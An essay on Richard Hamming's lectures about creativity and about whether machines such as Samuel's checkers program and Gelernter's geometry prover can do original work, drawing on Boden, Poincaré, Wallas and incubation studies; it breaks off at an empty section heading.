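# Richard Hamming on creativity, and whether machines can do original scientific work

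## Hamming's course and what he meant by creativity

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and then taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Engineers remember him mostly for error-correcting codes, which are used to find and repair mistakes in stored or transmitted data. In Monterey he gave a lecture course called "Learning to Learn". *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (Hamming, 1997) presents the lectures in 30 chapters, including three on whether machines can think and one on creativity.

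Most of his students were military officers working towards a master's degree. Hamming reckoned that technical knowledge doubles about every 17 years, and he repeated a common estimate that half of what an engineer learns at school is out of date within 15 years. Teaching more techniques would therefore be of limited use to his students. He aimed to prepare them for 2020, and told them that the technical material was only illustration: "Style of thinking is the center of the course." He doubted that anyone could put style into words, so he taught it as a painter teaches advanced students, by showing how he would have done things himself, mostly through stories of his own successes and failures.

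In chapter 25, on creativity, Hamming remarks that he had been discussing the subject for much of the course under the name of style. The chapter comes late in the book, between quantum mechanics and a chapter on experts, and far from the three chapters on artificial intelligence (6 to 8). The 1995 timetable on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming on Hamming* page has the same gap, with the AI lectures on 7, 11 and 13 April and the creativity lecture on 23 May. In chapter 25 he advises people about their own careers and makes no claim about whether a machine can create anything. He applies the words "novelty", "originality" and "creativity" to programs in the AI chapters instead. Hamming did not join the two discussions himself, so anyone who wants his view of machine creativity has to combine them.

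### Newness is cheap

Hamming opens chapter 25 by complaining that people treat creativity, originality and novelty as good things but seldom say how they differ. He says we don't need three words with the same meaning, but warns that he will not separate them perfectly, "or even well".

His way in is an anecdote. A friend in computing wanted to do something original with a computer, something no one had ever done. Hamming told him to multiply one random ten-digit number by another. There are about nine billion ten-digit numbers, so there are about 81×10<sup>18</sup> ways to choose two of them, and half that many if the order does not matter. A year has about 3×10<sup>16</sup> nanoseconds. A machine that did one of these multiplications every nanosecond would need more than 1,300 years to get through them all, so a pair picked at random is almost certainly one that nobody has tried. (A supercomputer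 doing 10<sup>18</sup> multiplications a second would finish in under a minute. Longer numbers restore the point.)

The friend was not pleased, though he would have been happy to compute the largest known prime. Hamming asks why one number should go into a record book and the other not. He answers that a record takes either a great deal of effort or a remarkable coincidence, and the random product involves neither. This explains record books well enough, but it is less useful as an account of creativity, because later in the chapter he agrees with someone who told him that the degree of creativity does not depend on how hard the act was. The example shows only that doing something for the first time is not enough to make it original or important.

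Hamming never defines originality beyond saying it is "more than" that. Philosophers have since defined it more precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) includes Maria Kronfeldner's proposal that a thing is original if its maker did not copy it, so Newton's calculus was original even if Leibniz had got there first. By that standard the random product is original even though it is worthless.

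### Value to whom?

Hamming says creative work must have value as well as novelty. He could paint a new picture, he says, but he would hardly call it a creative work of art. He then asks "value to whom?" A new theorem may be a creative act even if only a handful of people can appreciate it, so wide appreciation cannot be the test. Many artists whose work now sells for fortunes found no buyers in their lifetimes. He adds drily that this lets a lot of people conclude they must be great artists because nobody appreciates them.

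Science has the same trouble, and one of Hamming's two cases is continental drift. Thomas Dick clearly described what is now called continental drift in an 1838 book, and Alfred Wegener devoted a whole book to it in the early twentieth century, but official geology accepted the idea only after the Second World War. Hamming and his wife had each read Wegener as children, before they met. The matching sequences of rock along the coasts of Africa and South America persuaded them, though the matching outlines alone had not. Hamming blames the long delay on experts who would not look.

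People may miss the value of an idea because they are stubborn, but also because the idea is still incomplete or never reaches them. Scientific American's *From the Contracting Earth to early Supercontinents* describes an 1858 map by Antonio Snider-Pellegrini that joined Africa to America, for which he could offer no convincing mechanism apart from the biblical flood. Geologists had good reason to ask what could move a continent. Mourant, in *A Geological Near-Miss*, recalls that Wegener's 1912 hypothesis stayed almost unknown for years in Britain and America, largely because of the war and the hostility to German science that followed it. Mourant first heard of it in 1923, from an American physicist, and believed it immediately.

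Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas are the other case. In Hamming's version, biologists ignored them until 1900, when three people rediscovered genetics at the same time and only afterwards found Mendel's paper. Historians give a more complicated account. According to *Johann Gregor Mendel*, an article on his experimental work, several authors mentioned the 1866 paper over the next 34 years without grasping its main point, and there is some doubt whether Hugo de Vries, one of the three, was candid about how much he owed to it. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth*, a 2022 article, says that Carl Correns, another of the three, came across the paper as early as 1896. It also credits the three with formulating the "Mendelian laws", which Mendel himself never did. If that is right, the paper's readers supplied some of the value that biologists found in it in 1900.

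### Combining things across a distance

Hamming admits that he cannot say what "creativity" means, but he offers a working description. Creativity seems to him, "among other things", to be usefully putting together things that people had not seen as related. He suspects that the psychological distance between those things, meaning how unrelated they seemed beforehand, matters most.

One of Hamming's own examples is very simple. He had applied least squares, a standard way of fitting a formula to measurements, to a problem in magnetics. A colleague wrote up the work with Hamming as joint author, but Hamming felt he could not put his name to a paper that merely applied least squares. He consulted a physicist, a friend of his, and learned that the friend's own most requested reprint only applied standard circuit analysis to solid-state physics. The friend told Hamming that the magnetics paper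 was new in its area and that he should sign it.

The story supports the claim that an easy step can be valuable, though reprint requests are weak evidence. It also shows that the distance between two fields depends on who is judging it, which Hamming doesn't say. He was reluctant to sign because he saw hardly any distance between least squares and magnetics, but the people who worked on magnetics did. The phrase "not perceived to be related" therefore needs to specify by whom, the same question Hamming asked about value.

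His other case is the change of distance measure behind his error-correcting codes. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, traces the work to large computing machines, which have to carry out a huge number of operations without one error in the end result. To design a code, he needed to define how far apart two strings of bits are. The distance taught at school, which mathematicians call L2, comes from Pythagoras and is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Hamming used L1 instead, which for bits is the number of positions where the strings differ. For example, 0011001 and 0011011 differ only in the sixth position, so their distance is 1.

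Under that measure, a code can correct any single-bit error if every two permitted messages differ in at least three positions. When noise flips one bit, the received string is one step from the message sent and at least two steps from every other permitted message, so the receiver can correct the error by picking the nearest one. The design can be pictured as a sphere of radius 1 around each permitted message, with no two spheres touching. This picture fails under L2, because three differing positions give a distance of √3, about 1.73, which is less than two radii, so the spheres overlap.

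The change is mathematically tiny, since for bit strings L2 is only the square root of L1. Hamming asks how difficult it was for him to make it and does not really answer, saying only that apparently no one had done it before and that it advanced the field significantly. He also notes that Claude Shannon's papers on information theory contained an equivalent idea at about the same time, which was to choose the message most likely to have produced the received signal.

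### Hamming beside the philosophers

Hamming's definition is close to the one used in most of the literature, though he cites none of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists define a creative product as both new and valuable so often that this has become known as "the standard definition". Kant had already seen that a creative product must be valuable as well as new, because there can be "original nonsense". A random twenty-digit product is an example. Hamming adds the distance between the things being combined.

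The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise instead, and distinguishes three kinds of creativity. The first makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. The second explores an established style of thinking and finds unnoticed possibilities in it. In the third and deepest kind, someone changes the rules of the style, which makes previously impossible thoughts possible. Hamming's working description covers only combination, the kind that definitions usually mention, as Boden observes in *Computer Models of Creativity*, an article in *AI Magazine*. But his own best example doesn't fit that description well. He speaks of having to "discard" L2, and dropping a rule about distance that everyone takes for granted looks more like Boden's third kind, as when mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth postulate and got new geometries.

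Hamming and Boden agree on the role of combination, but Boden fills a gap in Hamming's account. Anyone can pair two unrelated ideas at random, so distance between ideas is as easy to achieve as newness. Boden also requires an intelligible path between the ideas that makes the pairing worthwhile. Hamming's definition covers this requirement only with the word "usefully."

Boden also distinguishes two senses of "new" that Hamming does not separate. An idea can be new to the person who has it, which she calls psychological creativity, or new to the whole of history, which she calls historical creativity. Hamming's "not done before" is the historical sense. Boden thinks the psychological sense is the one that matters for understanding how people come up with ideas, and it is arguably the one Hamming needed, since he wanted to make his students more creative. Correns wrote of his pea experiments,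 "I thought that I had found something new," but then accepted that Mendel had the same results and the same explanation. If Correns worked out the explanation alone, he was creative in the psychological sense, as Mendel had been, but not in the historical sense. If he had already absorbed Mendel's paper in 1896, his work was much less creative even in the psychological sense.

### Judging before history does

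In his chapter on information theory, Hamming tells his students to test any definition by asking how far it agrees with the concept they had before and how far it differs. His own closing description of creativity in chapter 25, "just another name for the great successes which make a difference in history", does badly on this test. Taken strictly, it means that Mendel's work was not creative in 1866 and became so in 1900, sixteen years after he died. Yet a few pages earlier Hamming offers Mendel as proof that science can fail to recognise creativity "when it happens", which implies that the work was creative before it was recognised. The closing line reads more like encouragement to his students than a definition, and the earlier remark is the better guide to what he thought.

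A worse problem with defining creativity by historical success is that good theories would count as uncreative if they were lost. In the next chapter, on experts, Hamming wonders how many good theories science has permanently lost, and says he cannot know.

One solution is to drop the value requirement altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that a thing can be creative without being good in any way, even for its maker, as long as it is new and was produced in the right way. Hamming's product of random numbers refutes only the view that newness is enough, since Hills and Bird can reply that multiplying random numbers is not the right way. Paisley Livingston proposes a milder change, which keeps value but requires only that the thing be effective for its intended purpose. This is close to Hamming's "usefully", and people can often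 check it without waiting for posterity.

People can judge an idea's usefulness early when somebody has already posed the problem and there is a way to test a solution. Hamming's own code is the clearest example. Any reader of the 1950 paper could flip a bit, run the checks and see that they located the error. It took longer to find out how much the code would matter. In 1961 Hamming stopped at Morris, Illinois, where the telephone company was installing its first non-experimental electronic exchange, which used his codes extensively. The installers told him that no installation had ever gone in so easily. Contemporaries have much less to go on when an idea also introduces the problem it solves, as Mendel's did. His readers could have grown peas, counted them and found the same ratios, but hardly anyone at the time had a question that those ratios answered.

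## How Hamming says a creative idea arrives

Hamming could not define creativity to his own satisfaction, but he thought he could describe how it usually happens. He took the pattern from introspection, history and the reports of people who had done great work. Someone dimly recognises a problem, spends time refining it and becomes emotionally committed to solving it. After long and intense thought, they either solve it or drop it for a while. Then, with luck, an answer suddenly appears. It is often wrong, and checking it may mean revising it or starting again. If it survives, they have to tidy it up so that others can follow it.

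### Finding the right form of the problem

Hamming warns against haste at the refining stage, because anyone who quickly puts a problem in its conventional form will probably find only the conventional solution. When stuck, he often asked himself, "If I had a solution, what would it look like?" He would ask whether it must obey a conservation law, where some quantity such as energy stays the same, whether there is a symmetry, and how each assumption enters and whether it is really necessary. Looking for conservation laws and symmetries narrows the search, while questioning the assumptions widens it to include options the person had excluded without noticing. These questions don't help someone who imposes the wrong constraint, such as a symmetry that the real solution lacks.

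Sometimes, he adds, the problem has to change to fit the solution. Hamming (1986) gives an example in *You And Your Research*, a talk to researchers at Bell Communications Research. Bell Labs would not hire him the large staff that other places used to write programs in binary, and he thought for a long time about leaving for an aircraft company. Then he asked why the machine could not write the programs, which pushed him into automatic programming very early. The danger in changing the problem is that people may swap a hard one for an easy one that nobody needs to solve. Hamming avoided this because his new problem was more general than the old one, so solving it would also make up for the missing staff.

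### How he found the error-correcting codes

Chapter 12 of the book is Hamming's fullest account of one of his own discoveries. He tells readers to "beware of any reports of this kind", since he can describe only the conscious part and a little of what lay beneath it. He habitually retraced his steps after each discovery, but the book came out about fifty years after this one.

In 1947–48 Hamming was using a relay computer in New York. As a junior user he got free time on it only at weekends, so he would load it with problems on Friday and promise his colleagues answers on Tuesday. When the machine detected an error, it would repeat the step up to three times before moving on to the next problem. One weekend it failed completely soon after he left. He apologised and promised the answers for the following Tuesday, but the same thing happened again. He angrily asked why a machine that could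 detect an error could not also find the wrong bit and flip it back.

Hamming already knew that three copies of a machine could take a majority vote, but that was far too expensive. He also knew a great deal about parity checks. A parity check is an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a group even, so a single flipped bit can be detected because it makes the number odd. His first design arranged the message in a rectangle, with a check on every row and column. If one bit is wrong, the checks fail for its row and column, which locates it.

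Some weeks later he was riding through New Jersey in the company mail car, going over the rectangular codes in his mind. "Suddenly, and I can give no reason for it," he realised that a triangle would need fewer checks. That ended his satisfaction with the rectangle, and he began to doubt the triangle too. Within a few miles he had thought of a cube, and soon afterwards of cubes in higher dimensions with only two positions along each side. For blocks of about 64 bits, his successive designs compare as follows:

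| Arrangement | Bits sent | Check bits among them |
|---|---|---|
| Square, 8 × 8 | 64 | 15 |
| Triangle | 66 | 11 |
| Cube, 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 10 |
| Six-dimensional cube, two positions per side | 64 | 7 |
| Final code | 63 | 6 |

He then tried to prove by counting that the many-dimensional cube was the best possible. In the 64-bit case, seven checks can come out in 128 ways, but the receiver has to distinguish only 65 situations: an error in any one of the 64 positions, or no error. Nearly half of the possible outcomes were unused. At that point he reached the office and had to go to a conference.

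After some days of other work, Hamming decided that the pattern of failed checks should be a binary number naming the position of the error, with zero meaning no error. Once he had specified what a solution would look like, the design followed easily. One check covers every position whose binary number ends in 1, another covers those with a 1 in the next place, and so on. Suppose 0011001 arrives as 0011011. The check on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 passes, but the checks on 2, 3, 6 and 7 and on 4, 5, 6 and 7 both fail. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, with the first check on the right, gives 110, which is binary for 6, so the receiver flips the sixth bit.

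Much of this matches Hamming's sequence. Each false solution improved the next attempt, and he reached the best code because he refused to trust one that merely looked good. He also says breakthroughs generally come only after great frustration. Here, though, frustration better explains why he took up the problem than how he solved it, since the better designs came weeks later, on a quiet drive and after some days of other work.

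Hamming's story also lacks other parts of the sequence. He did not shut out everything else, but spent three to six months on the work, "mainly working at odd moments" alongside his normal duties. His one sudden insight came while he was consciously reviewing the codes, so it is poor evidence that the mind solves problems during a break. He did take a break before the final design, but he describes what came after it as a decision, not a flash. The break may have helped him, but we can't tell from his story whether it did.

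### Saturation and time away

In the creativity chapter, Hamming recommends saturation, which means trying not to think seriously about anything but the problem for hours, days or even weeks. He reasons that dreams seem to rework the day's experiences, so if someone has been thinking about only one problem, the subconscious has nothing else to work on, and the answer may be there on waking. He also says that monomaniacal pursuit often fails and that dropping a problem for a while sometimes seems essential. Someone could follow both pieces of advice by saturating first and then stopping, but Hamming doesn't say how to know when to stop.

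The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that crediting the unconscious mind explains nothing. He argues that all cognitive processes are unconscious, even those involved in remembering a name, so one must still explain how the unconscious found the answer.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré did suggest a mechanism. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he recalls spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. Then he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that a class of them did exist. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had other ideas on a seaside walk and in the street during his military service.

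Poincaré compared ideas to hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Conscious work on a problem unhooks some of them, and they keep colliding after the work stops. Most of the combinations are useless and never reach consciousness, but a feeling for mathematical beauty lets the good ones through. Poincaré offered this filter only as a hypothesis. It would explain why sudden ideas are usually worth having, something Hamming does not explain. Poincaré also thought the rules for choosing among combinations were too delicate to state, so a machine could not do the choosing.

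Hamming and Poincaré agree that inspiration needs hard conscious work before it and checking after it. Poincaré felt perfectly certain on the omnibus, and he was right, but he warns that the feeling can be just as vivid when the idea is false. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him while he was half asleep in bed, so anyone who follows Hamming's advice and wakes up with the answer has particular reason to check it.

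In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas divided the creative process into preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Hamming's sequence has the same core, but it describes the beginning in more detail and adds presentation at the end. According to *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026), an article in *The Journal of Creative Behavior*, Wallas's stages still circulate as a foundational model of creativity.

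The agreement between these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not work independently. The Marginalian (2013) notes that Wallas relied partly on the accounts of famous inventors. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that Poincaré's lecture had inspired his own book on mathematical invention. Hamming had studied such reports for decades before he described his own discoveries, so he already knew how a discovery was supposed to happen.

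All of these people succeeded. Many others may have saturated themselves with a problem, gone on a trip and come back with nothing, but nobody asks them to write about it. Hamming says it is more efficient to study successes because there are so many ways of being wrong. Studying successes is a sensible way to find methods to try, but it can't show that those methods work. If nine in ten great scientists were obsessed with their problems, and so were nine in ten of those who failed, obsession made no difference.

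In the 1986 talk, Hamming said that some good friends at Bell Labs had worked as hard as he did, or harder, and had less to show for it, which he blamed on misapplied effort. He also admitted to using "a biased sample" when he asked only successful scientists whether great work was worth the struggle, but he did not raise the same concern about his account of how they had done it.

### What experiments say about taking a break

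Experiments avoid this problem because researchers also count the people who fail. In a typical incubation study, one group works on a problem continuously and another takes a break partway through, but both spend the same total time working. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled such studies and found that breaks helped. They helped more with divergent thinking, such as listing many uses for an object, than with puzzles that depend on a single insight.

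*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 195 results from 52 studies. The average benefit of taking a break was useful but modest, at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect.

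Some details support Hamming's advice more than others. Sio and Ormerod found that longer preparation made a break more effective, as he would expect. But on word puzzles, an undemanding task during the break helped more than rest did. This suggests that people didn't merely need a rest, and it doesn't support keeping everything else out of one's mind. Demanding tasks reduced the benefit in their analysis, perhaps because they stopped people from secretly working on the problem, or because unconscious work needs some of the same mental resources. Liu and colleagues did not find that the benefit depended on mental load.

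Psychologists disagree about why breaks help. *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period*, a 2014 review, lists several explanations other than unconscious work, including relaxation, chance cues from the surroundings, and the fading of old ideas that were blocking better ones. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, argues for unconscious work, relying particularly on experiments in which people take a break immediately after learning what the problem is. They have not yet tried anything, so if they still benefit, forgetting a bad approach cannot be the whole explanation. Yuan and Shen (2016), in a commentary on Gilhooly's article, accept unconscious work as an important explanation of incubation in divergent thinking but consider the mechanism still unclear.

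Forgetting can help too. In *Preventing fixation*, Gauselmann and Tempel (2024) used problems in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Telling people to forget misleading items protected them from getting stuck. This forgetting was deliberate, so an ordinary break may not work the same way. More than one mechanism is probably involved, as Sio and Ormerod concluded.

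The evidence is good enough to recommend taking a break from a problem, but it doesn't establish Hamming's view that the subconscious keeps working on it for weeks. Gilhooly's best evidence fits that view poorly, because Hamming and Poincaré both thought that unconscious work needed a long conscious effort first. Short laboratory tasks may be different from research.

Hamming said in 1986 that most great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind without knowing how to attack them. When they come across a new idea that bears on one of these problems, they drop everything else and pursue it. This fits the idea that chance cues help, because what the scientist was missing comes from outside and the scientist has to recognise it.

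### Analogies and hooks

Recognising the missing piece depends on memory. Hamming says analogy is probably the most important tool in creativity, and that knowledge is useful for analogy only if people can recall it without being led to it. He calls the associations that make this recall possible "hooks".

His example is the statistician John Tukey, a colleague at Bell Labs. Hamming found that Tukey often recalled a relevant fact that Hamming also knew but had not thought of. He put this down to Tukey's habit of turning new information over again and again, though Tukey may also just have had a better memory. Hamming tried to copy the habit. Whenever he learned something, he tried to think of uses for it that had not yet come up. He thought this gave him a better chance of finding an analogy, but he doesn't describe a discovery that came from it.

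More hooks bring up more analogies, both good and bad. Harnad points out that fruitless analogies outnumber creative ones, and thinks that preparation narrows the options. Hamming similarly says that experts have often found poor analogies useful. An analogy only needs to suggest what to do next, and the person using it must be ready to abandon it when it stops fitting.

Hamming illustrates this with the chemist August Kekulé, who is supposed to have dreamed of snakes biting their own tails and woken up with the idea that carbon compounds could form rings. Kekulé told the story publicly in 1890, 25 years after he published his ring structure for benzene, and some historians of chemistry doubt that he had the dream. Even if he did, he had been working on the structure of carbon compounds for years, so the dream would show at most how a prepared chemist arrived at a hypothesis. Hamming's point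 about loose analogies doesn't depend on the story, but the story is too uncertain to support his claims about the subconscious.

### Deadlines, habits and dropping a problem

Hamming did not think creativity needed peaceful surroundings. He would promise a result by a certain date with no idea how to get it, and then, "like a cornered rat", have to find something. In the book he says he was surprised how often this worked, and in the 1986 talk he says he sometimes failed, but he gives no count of either. A deadline can make someone concentrate, but it also encourages the conventional solutions Hamming warned against, since those are the quickest to find.

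Hamming believed that people could become more creative by changing their habits, starting with small ones, but not by "simple tricks and easy methods". Research on training courses gives this some support. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis by Sio and a colleague, covers 169 studies over five decades. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations, but it fell to about 0.3 after correction for publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often. The typical study had only about 50 participants. *Creativity Enhancement Methods*, another meta-analysis, puts the benefit of complex training courses at 0.66 and found no publication bias, although results varied widely.

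Training therefore probably raises performance on creativity tasks, though how much is disputed. This doesn't establish whether it leads to important discoveries. Harnad doubts that tests of divergent thinking measure creativity at all, because real creative achievements are too rare and varied to check the tests against. Hamming was talking about habits built up over a career, which studies of short courses hardly test.

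His last piece of advice is to learn to drop a wrong problem. Hamming says Einstein was tremendously creative when young, but began looking for a unified theory in mid-life and had almost nothing to show for it. Einstein never found the theory, though his other work in those years included a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that became central to the study of quantum entanglement. Hamming thought very creative people were the most likely to get stuck on a wrong problem, because their earlier successes convince them they can solve anything.

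It is much harder to recognise a wrong problem while working on it. In the 1986 talk Hamming says that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, which is why nobody he knew at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity. But the creative process he describes includes long periods without a workable attack, so lacking one is not a reliable sign that it is time to quit. He also remarks that people call you strong-willed if you win and stubborn if you lose, but this doesn't help you decide beforehand whether to continue. His most practical suggestion is to change fields significantly about every seven years. Someone who does that will eventually leave a wrong problem without having to recognise it, though they may leave some good ones too.

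## What Hamming's AI lectures say about original programs

In chapters 6 to 8 Hamming asked whether machines can think, and described several programs that had done surprising things. He considered the question practical for his students, because an officer who was sure that computers cannot think would be slow to use them, while one who was sure that they can would be likely to end up with "a first class failure".

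The word "think" was hard to define from the start. In a discussion at Bell Labs in the late 1940s, a Jesuit-trained engineer defined thinking as what humans can do and machines cannot. Hamming and his colleagues answered that better machines and programs might reduce any difference he named, and perhaps leave none. The definition keeps thinking exclusive to humans only by excluding whatever machines become able to do. Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence I* (2003), a later set of slides for the course, uses chess as an example. By this definition, chess would have stopped requiring intelligence on the day a machine beat the world champion.

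### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers (draughts). It could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it had to judge unfinished positions. For this it used a formula that gave points for control of the centre, kings, mobility, pinned pieces and so on, with a weight on each. Samuel left the program to find good weights for itself. As Hamming describes it, the procedure went like this:

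1. Copy the program and slightly alter one or more weights in the copy.
2. Play the two versions against each other for, say, ten games, and keep the winner.
3. Go on altering the same weights until no small change helps.
4. Switch to other weights, and keep going round.

Hamming notes that the winner of a match is only probably the better version. If one version has a 55% chance of winning each game and there are no draws, it will lose a ten-game match about a quarter of the time. Small gains can still build up over many matches. Hamming says the program became much better than Samuel and beat a Connecticut state champion.

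Playing whole games to test every small change takes a long time, so Samuel's actual program also learned from single moves. It scored a position with the formula, then looked several moves ahead and worked out a second score from the positions it found there. If the two scores differed, the first was probably wrong, so the program adjusted the formula's weights.

In either version, Samuel supplied the list of features and the method of adjustment, but he could not have supplied the final weights because he did not know them. This makes the program a good example for Hamming, who asks whether it isn't fair to say that the program learned from experience.

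### The triangle proof

Hamming's other main example is a program that proved theorems in school geometry. Its most famous result concerned a triangle with two equal sides, where the task is to show that the two base angles are equal. Most people would draw a line from the top corner to the base and show that the two halves are congruent, meaning identical in shape and size. The program added no lines. It took triangle ABC, in which BA and BC are the equal sides, and compared it with triangle CBA, which is the same triangle with its corners read in the opposite order:

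1. Side BA of the first triangle equals side BC of the second, because the theorem assumes it.
2. Side BC of the first equals side BA of the second, for the same reason.
3. The angle at B is the same in both.
4. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent.
5. The angle at A in the first triangle corresponds to the angle at C in the second, so these angles are equal.

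It is like cutting the triangle out of paper, turning it over and finding that it fits its own outline.

Hamming calls the proof elegant, correct and surprising. He says that the people who wrote the program did not know the proof and few others did, although it was in a footnote in his own copy of Euclid. He is therefore inclined to say that the program showed originality, but he points out that the programmers had told it to try to prove a theorem as it stood, and to draw extra lines only when stuck. He says more students would find the same proof if their teachers gave them that instruction, and concludes that "in a sense, it was programmed in."

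### Who found the proof?

The history is more complicated than Hamming's version. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) credits the proof to Pappus of Alexandria, who worked around AD 320. Euclid's proof is much longer and needs several extra lines. In the nineteenth century, the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) made fun of Pappus's version. So the proof was already old by the computer age, though it was new to the people who came across it then.

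It is also unclear how much credit a computer deserves for the rediscovery. Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University, found a 1981 interview with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said he had found the proof himself by simulating on paper what a machine might do. ThatsMaths concludes that people had wrongly attributed the proof to a computer.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the proof appears twice in the same interview. Minsky worked out his imaginary machine in the summer of 1956. He gave it general techniques, such as looking for congruent triangles that contain the two angles, and told it to try new combinations when old ones failed. He expected a long search ending in Euclid's proof, but within a few hours the rules had led him to compare the triangle with itself. His colleague Nathaniel Rochester was so impressed that he went back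 to IBM and recruited a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a real program. The program was working by 1959, and when Gelernter gave it the theorem, it found Pappus's proof.

If this is right, Hamming was mistaken on one point that matters to his argument. Rochester knew the proof before Gelernter started, so it can't have surprised everyone behind the program. It did surprise Minsky, in 1956, and his experience still shows that rules can lead to a proof their author did not foresee, which is what Hamming needs to show. But someone who follows rules by hand may add a little judgement without noticing, and a computer run excludes this. Hamming therefore combines two events, the 1956 simulation, which is better evidence of surprise, and the 1959 program, which is better evidence that the rules were enough. He may have been telling the story for a long time, since the references in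 *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) include his 1963 article on the intellectual implications of computers.

Hamming attributes the proof to the order of search, but Minsky thought that his machine's originality came from its ignorance. A person feels it is silly to treat one triangle as two, but the machine's rules contained nothing to discourage this. Deakin quotes an earlier writer who wondered why apparently none of the millions of children taught the conventional proof had discovered the simple one. According to ThatsMaths, at least one did, in an examination, and the examiner marked it wrong. This fits Minsky's explanation rather well, because people's sense of what a proper proof looks like kept them from finding or accepting the simple one.

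The method had limits, however. Minsky next tried the theorem that a triangle is isosceles if the bisectors of two of its angles have equal length, but neither he nor his imaginary machine could prove it.

Hamming's third example is from music, but he draws less from it. At Bell Labs, Max Mathews and John Pierce programmed computers to play music and then to compose it. The composing programs followed rules of composition and used random numbers wherever the rules left a choice. Hamming doesn't discuss whether any of this was original. He says a computer can now produce any sound a recording can hold, so the remaining question is which sounds are worth producing.

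### The rote objection

Hamming expected his readers to resist the idea that a program can be original. He says that once a program can do something, people regard it as mere routine, even if the program uses random numbers from the real world. Similarly, people agree on a reasonable test of learning or originality, but when somebody writes a program that passes it, many see that the test had a mechanical solution and withdraw the credit. On these terms, no machine could ever demonstrate originality.

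Hamming replies that people get procedures from outside too. A geometry course is an attempt to load a program into a student who couldn't solve the problems before. The main difference he sees is that people need a lot of repetition and forget much of what they are taught, while a machine needs to be given the program only once. If being given a method rules out originality, then students aren't original either. He asks readers who deny that Samuel's program is original whether they can show that they are original themselves, and by what test.

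In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered in 1950 that nobody can be certain their original work did not grow from what their teachers had taught them.

A critic can ask who did the difficult part without claiming that everything a program does is routine. In the geometry example it was mostly the programmers, who decided that the program should look for congruent triangles before adding any lines. An isosceles triangle with no added lines contains only one triangle, so the program had hardly anything to compare it with except itself. By this standard the geometry program deserves little credit, as Hamming more or less concedes. Samuel's program deserves more. Lovelace's remark is literally true of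 it, since Samuel knew how to order it to look for better weights, but he did not know what those weights would be.

Hamming's reply therefore answers only the crude version of the objection. It shows that getting a method from someone else doesn't automatically rule out originality, but it doesn't show that the geometry program was original, because a student who mechanically applies a method from class isn't being original either.

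Withdrawing credit is sometimes reasonable. If the programmers had stored Pappus's proof and the program had just printed it, anyone who found out should have stopped calling the program's proof original. Hamming can't object to people looking inside the program, because in chapter 7 he suggests that thinking may depend on how something is done. He feels that a child learning to multiply two three-digit numbers is thinking. When he does the multiplication himself, it feels more like a conditioned response, and when a computer does it, he doesn't feel that the machine is thinking at all. He can fairly object to people withdrawing the credit no matter what they find inside. In chapter 8 he asks readers what evidence would persuade them that they were wrong, and someone who holds the rote objection can't name any.

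In a parenthesis in chapter 8, Hamming also replies to people who say that machines will never do some clearly specified thing. He wonders whether "clearly specified" means that you can write a program for it. If so, any test precise enough to settle the argument will sooner or later have a mechanical solution. This would explain why people keep withdrawing credit from machines. It would also make originality unusually hard to test, since nobody can specify an original result in much detail before someone has produced it.

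### Two kinds of novelty

Near the end of chapter 7, Hamming distinguishes logical from psychological novelty. A result is logically novel if it does not already follow from the starting points, and psychologically novel if it surprises someone. He says that a working machine produces only psychological novelty, but plenty of it, since programs constantly surprise the people who write them. He warns against calling psychological novelty trivial. All of mathematics follows from its postulates, definitions and logic, so no theorem is logically novel.

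Hamming then asks whether people can produce logical novelty either, since past experience often turns out to have led them to the great discoveries they report. His comparison works well for mathematics but less well for the rest of science, because a discovery does not follow from a scientist's past the way a theorem follows from postulates. Mendel's training prepared him to count peas, but nobody could have deduced the ratios from that training, so he had to grow the plants. Observations can add something that the starting points did not contain, whether a person makes them or a machine receives them as new data.

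Some people hope to escape the problem by adding randomness. Hamming accepts the logic of the claim that a random source contains all knowledge, because monkeys at typewriters would eventually type every book in the British Museum, and the next theory of physics would eventually turn up in random noise. But he says that the wait is far too long and that people can't always recognise information when they see it. A machine that typed a billion random 20-character strings of letters and spaces every second would need more than a trillion years on average to produce one particular string. Samuel's program avoided both problems by making small changes to a formula that already worked and using games to decide which changes to keep.

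### Hamming's doubts

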